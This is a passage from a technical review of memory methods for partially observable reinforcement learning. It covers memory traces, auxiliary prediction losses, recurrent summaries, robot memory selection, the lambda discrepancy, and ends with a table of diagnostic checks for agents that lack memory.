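An agent without memory learned to walk to one of the two objects but chose between them at random. Agents with any of the three memories eventually reached about the same reward, so the memories differ in the resources needed to get there. The comparison gives CORA an advantage, because its input already identifies each object and its position, whereas the other agents had to learn this from images.

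Other results don't consistently favour one design. Penzkofer and colleagues cite a study in which Transformer-XL did well on memory tasks of limited length, but a GRU did better on endless ones. Another transformer needed less experience than an LSTM but more computing time. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) tested an agent that used two networks with memory on tasks it hadn't trained on, and found that training collapsed when neither network used a GRU.

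### Memory traces

Recurrent networks and transformers are hard to analyse because training determines what they keep. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, studied a much simpler memory, a moving average of all past observations:

$$z_t = \kappa z_{t-1} + (1-\kappa)\,y_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the latest observation, written as a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, and the forgetting factor $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. An observation from $j$ steps ago has weight $(1-\kappa)\kappa^j$. The trace has one number per possible observation, however long the history is, and it can include past actions in the same way.

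Eberhard and colleagues prove that averaging preserves information about the order of events. If $\kappa$ is a rational number above 0, two different finite histories never have the same trace.

If $\kappa = 1/2$ and an agent in the Tiger problem hears left, right, right, the trace's entry for left is $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ and its entry for right is $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. In binary, these are 0.001 and 0.110. The digits show when each growl came, with the latest first, so we can read the whole history from the trace.

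An irrational $\kappa$ can give different histories the same trace. If $\kappa = (\sqrt5-1)/2 \approx 0.618$, then $\kappa + \kappa^2 = 1$, so each growl has the same weight as the two before it combined. The sequences "left, left, right" and "right, right, left" then have the same trace.

Even when the history can be recovered from its trace in principle, it may be hard to use. If two histories agree on their last $m$ observations, their traces are at most $\sqrt2\,\kappa^m$ apart, which is about a millionth when $\kappa = 1/2$ and $m = 20$. To give them different values, the agent has to learn a function that changes very steeply. Eberhard and colleagues therefore consider only functions that change by at most $L$ times the distance between two traces. They measure how many meaningfully different functions remain, and call the logarithm of that number the metric entropy. It appears in their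 bound on the error when an agent estimates the value of a fixed policy from recorded runs. For a given error, the number of runs in the bound grows in proportion to the metric entropy.

**Below 1/2.** When $\kappa < 1/2$, the latest observation has more weight than all earlier ones together. Traces therefore form separate clusters according to the latest observation, each cluster splits according to the one before, and so on. In this range, traces and windows are equivalent. A trace can represent any function of an $m$-step window if the slope is allowed to reach

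$$L = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,(1-2\kappa)\,\kappa^{m-1}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of possible values. The metric entropy is of order $|\Omega|^m$ in both cases, where $|\Omega|$ is the number of possible observations.

Conversely, a window of length $\log(L/\varepsilon)/\log(1/\kappa)$, rounded up, can match any function of the trace with slope $L$ to within $\varepsilon$. For $L = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, five steps are enough if $\kappa = 0.25$. The result also holds for $\kappa$ above 1/2, but the window gets much longer. With $\kappa = 0.9$ and the same $L$ and $\varepsilon$, the formula gives 66 steps.

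When $\kappa$ is above 1/2, the clusters can overlap, but this doesn't matter if the overlapping histories never occur or have similar values. Suppose the sign in a T-maze is the $k$-th most recent observation when the agent reaches the junction. Eberhard and colleagues set $\kappa = (k-1)/k$, which gives the sign the largest possible weight. This weight is at least $1/(ek)$, where $e \approx 2.72$, so the traces for the two signs are at least $\sqrt2/(ek)$ apart. If the values after the two signs differ by 2, a slope of $\sqrt2\,e\,k$ is enough to fit both.

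For $k = 70$, the traces are 0.0075 apart and the slope is 269. With $\kappa = 1/2$, the traces would be only about $10^{-21}$ apart, a difference that ordinary computer arithmetic would lose to rounding next to the larger numbers in the trace.

This gives their T-maze theorem, in which the metric entropy needed to evaluate a policy without error grows at least like $|\Omega|^k$ for windows but at most like $k^{|\Omega|-1}$ for traces. With four possible observations and $k = 70$, these expressions are about $10^{42}$ and 343,000.

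A large $\kappa$ also helps when observations are noisy and the hidden state changes slowly, because the trace averages out the noise. But if the state changes often, old observations are misleading, so a smaller $\kappa$ is better.

Eberhard and colleagues tested both memories on a noisy random walk. The agent starts in the middle of a line of 1,001 states and jumps up to 100 states left or right at each step. Going over the right edge gives a reward of +1, going over the left edge gives −1, and either returns the agent to the middle. The line is divided into 11 sections, and the agent observes its own section half the time and a random one otherwise.

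The agent only had to predict future rewards, using a weighted sum of features. These are the numbers of weights for each memory:

| Memory | Number of weights | With $m = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 11 | 11 |
| Last $m$ observations, each separate | $11m$ | 55 |
| Every possible window of $m$ observations | $11^m$ | 161,051 |

Over 100 repetitions, the trace predicted significantly better than the full set of windows. Long windows could have done well with perfect weights, but they had too many weights for the agent to learn. The middle option has few weights and is more flexible than the trace, but it did no better.

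In the other experiment, an agent with a neural network learned to act in T-mazes of different lengths. One version received the last $k$ observations, and the other received the current observation and a trace with $\kappa = (k-1)/k$. The trace version succeeded more often in long corridors, because the network for the long window became very large and hard to train.

Both versions depended on Eberhard and colleagues knowing the length of the corridor. The T-maze also suits traces because the sign appears only once. If irrelevant signs appeared at random along the corridor, they would change the same entries of the trace as the first sign, and the agent would have to learn a much steeper function to distinguish the first sign's contribution. A GRU can avoid this problem by closing its gate after the first sign, which a trace can't do because it is a fixed average.

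### Using predictions to train a memory

If rewards are too rare for a network to learn what to remember, a designer can add an auxiliary loss, a second training goal that also depends on the agent state. A natural choice is to predict the next reward and observation, since these predictions define an information state.

*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* trained a Transformer-XL agent to describe its situation in a fixed template that covered its position, goal, next subgoal, what it was carrying, and whether its last action had helped. The simulator supplied the correct descriptions during training, but the agent never received them as input. The agent played 60 grid-world tasks in which it earned a reward only for reaching the goal.

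The effect of the extra loss depended on the task's difficulty. On the 15 easiest tasks, the agent did well with or without it. The loss improved performance on all of the next 15, where the agent had to create the goal object first, often by a lot. It also helped on almost half of the third group, but agents with and without it failed on the hardest one. On two tasks from the second group, predicting only goals and subgoals helped little, with returns of around 0.1, whereas predicting position and progress worked well. The method needs a simulator that reveals hidden facts, so these results don't show how much an agent would gain from predicting only its own observations.

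Kar and colleagues argue against prediction as a training goal, because accurate predictions may require a much larger memory than good actions do. In their method, the agent state takes one of a limited number of values, and a network chooses the next value at random with learned probabilities. The update is then like an action. If $\nu$ gives the probabilities for the next agent state and $\pi$ those for the action, training moves the weights in the direction

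$$\sum_t G_t\,\nabla\big[\log \nu(z_t \mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t) + \log \pi(a_t \mid z_t)\big],$$

where $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards. This makes updates and actions more likely if high rewards followed them. The learner doesn't need to backpropagate through earlier steps.

They compared this with two methods that learn approximate information states by prediction, on five small problems that included a maze, machine repair and medical treatment. After a million steps, their method had the highest median score over ten repetitions on all five problems. The scores are each repetition's best result during training, which favours a method whose performance fluctuates, as theirs did on the mazes. They also ran the competing methods with standard settings instead of tuning them for each problem.

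A test on robots gives weaker evidence in the same direction. *Divide-and-Remember* added a prediction loss to a memory otherwise trained only to imitate demonstrated actions, and found no gain. Imitation already gave its agents a training signal at every step. Together, these results suggest that prediction helps mainly when the reward signal is too sparse to train the memory.

### Replacing the record with a summary

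An agent can keep its most recent steps exactly and summarise everything older. Wang and colleagues designed such an agent, which they call Recurrent Summary Memory. It works in segments of 32 steps:

1. The agent stores the steps of the current segment and attends to all of them, as an ordinary transformer does.
2. It also attends to a summary of everything earlier, which consists of four vectors of 256 numbers.
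3. When the segment is full, the network writes four new vectors, based on the old summary and the 32 steps.
4. The new summary replaces the old one, and the agent clears the stored steps.

Training uses only the usual reinforcement learning losses, and later errors adjust how the network writes earlier summaries. The agent needs 250 kB of storage however long the history is, which after 4,000 steps is about 1% of what the full-history transformer uses. An earlier method, Memo, adds four new vectors per segment without removing the old ones, so its storage still grows, but at an eighth of the full transformer's rate.

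A fact has to survive every rewrite until the agent needs it. A 500-step training run involves 15 rewrites, and a 4,000-step run about 125. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of losing the fact, it would survive the shorter run 86% of the time but the longer one only 28% of the time. Adding new information to the old vectors instead of replacing them can make the vectors keep growing, and Wang and colleagues found that replacing them was more stable.

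The same idea applies to conversation. Kar and colleagues describe a chatbot that stores the user's intent, what has already been mentioned and the progress of the dialogue, and updates them after each message. This is enough to interpret a reply such as "yes", whose meaning depends on context. But this summary won't contain the exact wording of an earlier message if the user later refers to it.

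*Divide-and-Remember* measured this loss in robots. All its agents used the same pretrained robot-control model and could keep 64 tokens in memory, where a token is a vector the model uses to represent a piece of an image. Of the methods compared, HAMLET compresses each step into learned vectors, and RB-VLA keeps a recurrent belief. The paper's own method selects 64 of the original image tokens. It takes 128 candidates at a time, keeps the better half, pools the survivors and repeats until 64 remain.

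These are the success rates in percent on 16 simulated tasks, grouped by type:

| What the robot has to remember | HAMLET | RB-VLA | Selected image pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A movement it saw or made | 24.8 | 22.6 | 47.5 |
| An object in a short video | 24.5 | 26.4 | 28.9 |
| An object in a long video | 24.8 | 24.3 | 31.7 |
| When to act | 39.3 | 10.7 | 31.3 |
| Changes in the scene | 24.8 | 24.9 | 23.8 |
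| A count of events | 59.9 | 50.9 | 58.2 |

Compressing the history into a vector loses spatial detail. On a task in which the robot had to repeat a route around sticks, keeping selected pieces of the history gave a success rate of 59%, compared with 10% for HAMLET and almost zero for RB-VLA. But a compressed vector is good at tracking things that change gradually, such as elapsed time, which a method that keeps selected pieces has to reconstruct from snapshots.

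The selection method succeeded 38.6% of the time, averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, compared with 32.2% for HAMLET and 17.9% for the model without memory. On a real robot, the selection method succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, compared with 22 for evenly spaced frames and 3 for no memory. The limit of 64 applies only to what the policy reads, and the robot also has to store the frames it selects from.

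### Changing the memory and the length of the test

The simplest check is to give the agent more memory and see whether its return rises. If it does, the old memory was probably too small. But a larger memory often means a larger network, which can help for other reasons. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, found that wider networks earned higher returns on a walking task even when the amount of information stayed the same. A fair comparison therefore also needs a larger network with the old memory.

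If the return stays the same or falls, the result is ambiguous. The missing clue may lie further back than even the longer memory reaches, as in the T-maze, or the agent may need more training. In *Divide-and-Remember*, raising the limit from 64 to 256 tokens increased the success rate from 38.6% to 50.1%, but the rate fell to 46.4% at 512 tokens, where the agent was still improving when training stopped.

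A second check is to run the trained agent for longer than it ran in training. Wang and colleagues did this in two tests, with runs eight times the training length. In the first, the hidden layout stayed the same, so the agent had to retain what it had learned. In the second, the layout changed during the run, so the agent also had to replace outdated information. Their summary agent maintained its performance in the first test and adapted better than the alternatives in the second. The full-history transformer and Memo, which keep more information, got worse as the runs got longer. A network can store a fact and still fail to use it if it hasn't learned to find it among so many others.

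They also interfered with the summary. Clearing it removed its benefit, and replacing it with a summary from another task made the agent act as if it were in that task. This shows that the policy used the summary. Good performance alone wouldn't show this, because an agent can ignore its memory and still do well if the task doesn't require one.

### Comparing with an agent that sees more

Tao and colleagues recommend training two further agents that are identical except that one sees only the current observation and the other receives more of the hidden state. They call the task memory-improvable if the better-informed agent gets more reward. The difference in reward shows how much an agent could gain from memory.

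Without this check, it is easy to credit memory with gains that come from something else. On some walking tasks with hidden velocities, recurrent agents did better than memoryless agents that saw the full state. Recovering the missing information can't explain this advantage, because the memoryless agents already had it, so the difference must have come from the type of network. In Tao and colleagues' own set of tasks, three methods with memory scored between the two reference agents.

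However, an agent that relies on memory may be unable to match one that sees everything. In the Tiger problem, an agent that sees the tiger earns +10 at every step, while an agent with the best possible memory averages 1.08. It is fairer to compare with an agent that has perfect memory but no other information about the hidden state. In Battleship, that agent would see a grid marked with all previous hits and misses, but not the ships.

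If hidden information is available during training, it can also help the agent learn. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates values and is no longer needed after training. Giving the critic only the hidden state causes a problem, because the value also depends on what the agent remembers, so the same state can have different values. For example, when the tiger is on the left, an agent that has heard two growls on the left opens the right door and gets +10, but one that has misheard both growls as coming from the right opens the left door and gets −100.

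Louette and colleagues prove that the hidden state and the policy's agent state are together enough for the critic, even if the agent state has lost much of the history. The critic therefore doesn't need a second recurrent network. In a simulated chase between two drones, this critic reached the same final return as a critic with its own memory and learned faster. With a wall in the arena, it did slightly better than a critic that used only the hidden state.

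### The lambda discrepancy

Sometimes hidden information is unavailable even in training. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) showed that an agent can still detect that its memory is missing something it needs, by comparing two estimates of the same values made in different ways.

One way to estimate the value of an agent state is to average the returns that followed it. Another is temporal-difference learning, which uses the current value estimate for the next agent state and so assumes that the next state contains everything relevant about the past. The two methods agree in the long run if that assumption holds, but can differ if it doesn't.

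A parameter $\lambda$ interpolates between them. Let $g_t^{(n)}$ be the sum of the next $n$ discounted rewards plus the discounted estimate for the agent state that follows. The target for learning is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1}g_t^{(n)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, only the one-step target counts, and in the limit $\lambda = 1$, only the actual return does. The lambda discrepancy is the typical difference between the values that two settings produce:

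$$\Lambda = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q^{\lambda_1}(z,a) - Q^{\lambda_2}(z,a)\big)^2\Big]}.$$

The average is over the agent states and actions that occur under the current policy, so an agent can estimate it from its own experience.

Take a T-maze agent that sees only the latest observation, walks to the junction and then turns north with probability 2/3. With Bakker's rewards of 4 and −0.1 and no discounting, the two methods give:

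| Observation | Average of actual returns ($\lambda = 1$) | One-step estimate ($\lambda = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| North sign | 2.63 | 1.95 |
| South sign | 1.27 | 1.95 |
| Corridor or junction | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The north sign is worth more because this agent usually turns north. The one-step method doesn't capture this, because both signs lead to the same corridor observation. The difference is 0.68 at the signs and zero elsewhere. In a corridor of length 70, the sign is one of 71 observations, so the discrepancy over the whole run is only $0.68/\sqrt{71} = 0.08$. A designer should therefore also look at the differences at individual agent states. If the agent remembers the sign, the differences disappear.

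The discrepancy depends on the policy. If the agent tosses a coin at the junction, both signs are worth 1.95 and the discrepancy is zero, although the agent still lacks the memory it needs. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy has a non-zero discrepancy, almost all do, so changing the policy slightly is enough to reveal the problem.

In a few problems, the discrepancy is zero for every policy. In Parity Check, for example, the agent sees two colours in sequence, then has to go up if they match and down if they don't. Neither colour alone predicts the reward, so every observation has the same average return. Adding one bit of memory with a random update rule almost always makes the discrepancy nonzero, because the agent state then contains some information about both colours.

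The check can also flag a memory that is sufficient for acting optimally. A T-maze agent that remembers the sign but not its position can act optimally, yet with discounting its two estimates differ. If there are two corridor squares before the junction and $\gamma = 0.9$, the average return from the corridor is 3.42, while the one-step estimate is 3.27. A non-zero discrepancy shows that the agent state isn't fully Markov, but not that the agent is losing reward.

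Allen and colleagues also used the discrepancy for training, by giving a recurrent agent two value estimates, one with $\lambda$ near 0 and one near 1, and adding their squared difference to the loss. Over 30 runs on each of Battleship, a partially hidden Pac-Man and two large rocksample problems, this agent learned faster and finished with significantly higher returns than an ordinary recurrent agent. On the larger rocksample problem, the ordinary agent learned to leave immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved.

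### From symptom to remedy

No single check identifies the cause of a low return, but together they narrow it down:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The return rises whenever the memory gets longer | Useful evidence still drops out of the memory | A longer window, a trace with slower forgetting, or a recurrent network |
| The return stays at chance for every length, but an agent that sees the clue succeeds | The clue is older than the memory, or training segments are too short to link it to the reward | A memory and segments longer than the longest delay, or a buffer that the agent controls |
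| A longer memory lowers the return, but less so with more data | Overfitting or unfinished training | More data and training, or a smaller memory |
| The agent does well at the training length but fails in longer runs | The summary loses facts over many rewrites, or the network can't search a longer record | Longer training runs, or a fixed-size memory tested at the full length |
| Clearing the memory changes nothing | The task doesn't need memory, or the agent hasn't learned to use it | A comparison with a better-informed agent, then an auxiliary loss if there is a gap |
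| An agent with the full hidden state does no better | Memory isn't the bottleneck | Better exploration, a different network or other training settings |
| The lambda discrepancy and the gap to a perfect-memory agent are both large | The agent state merges histories with different values | A larger memory, or the discrepancy as an extra loss |
| The discrepancy is near zero, but the gap remains | The policy or the symmetry of the task hides the problem, or exploration is poor | A slightly different policy and a random bit of memory, then a new measurement |
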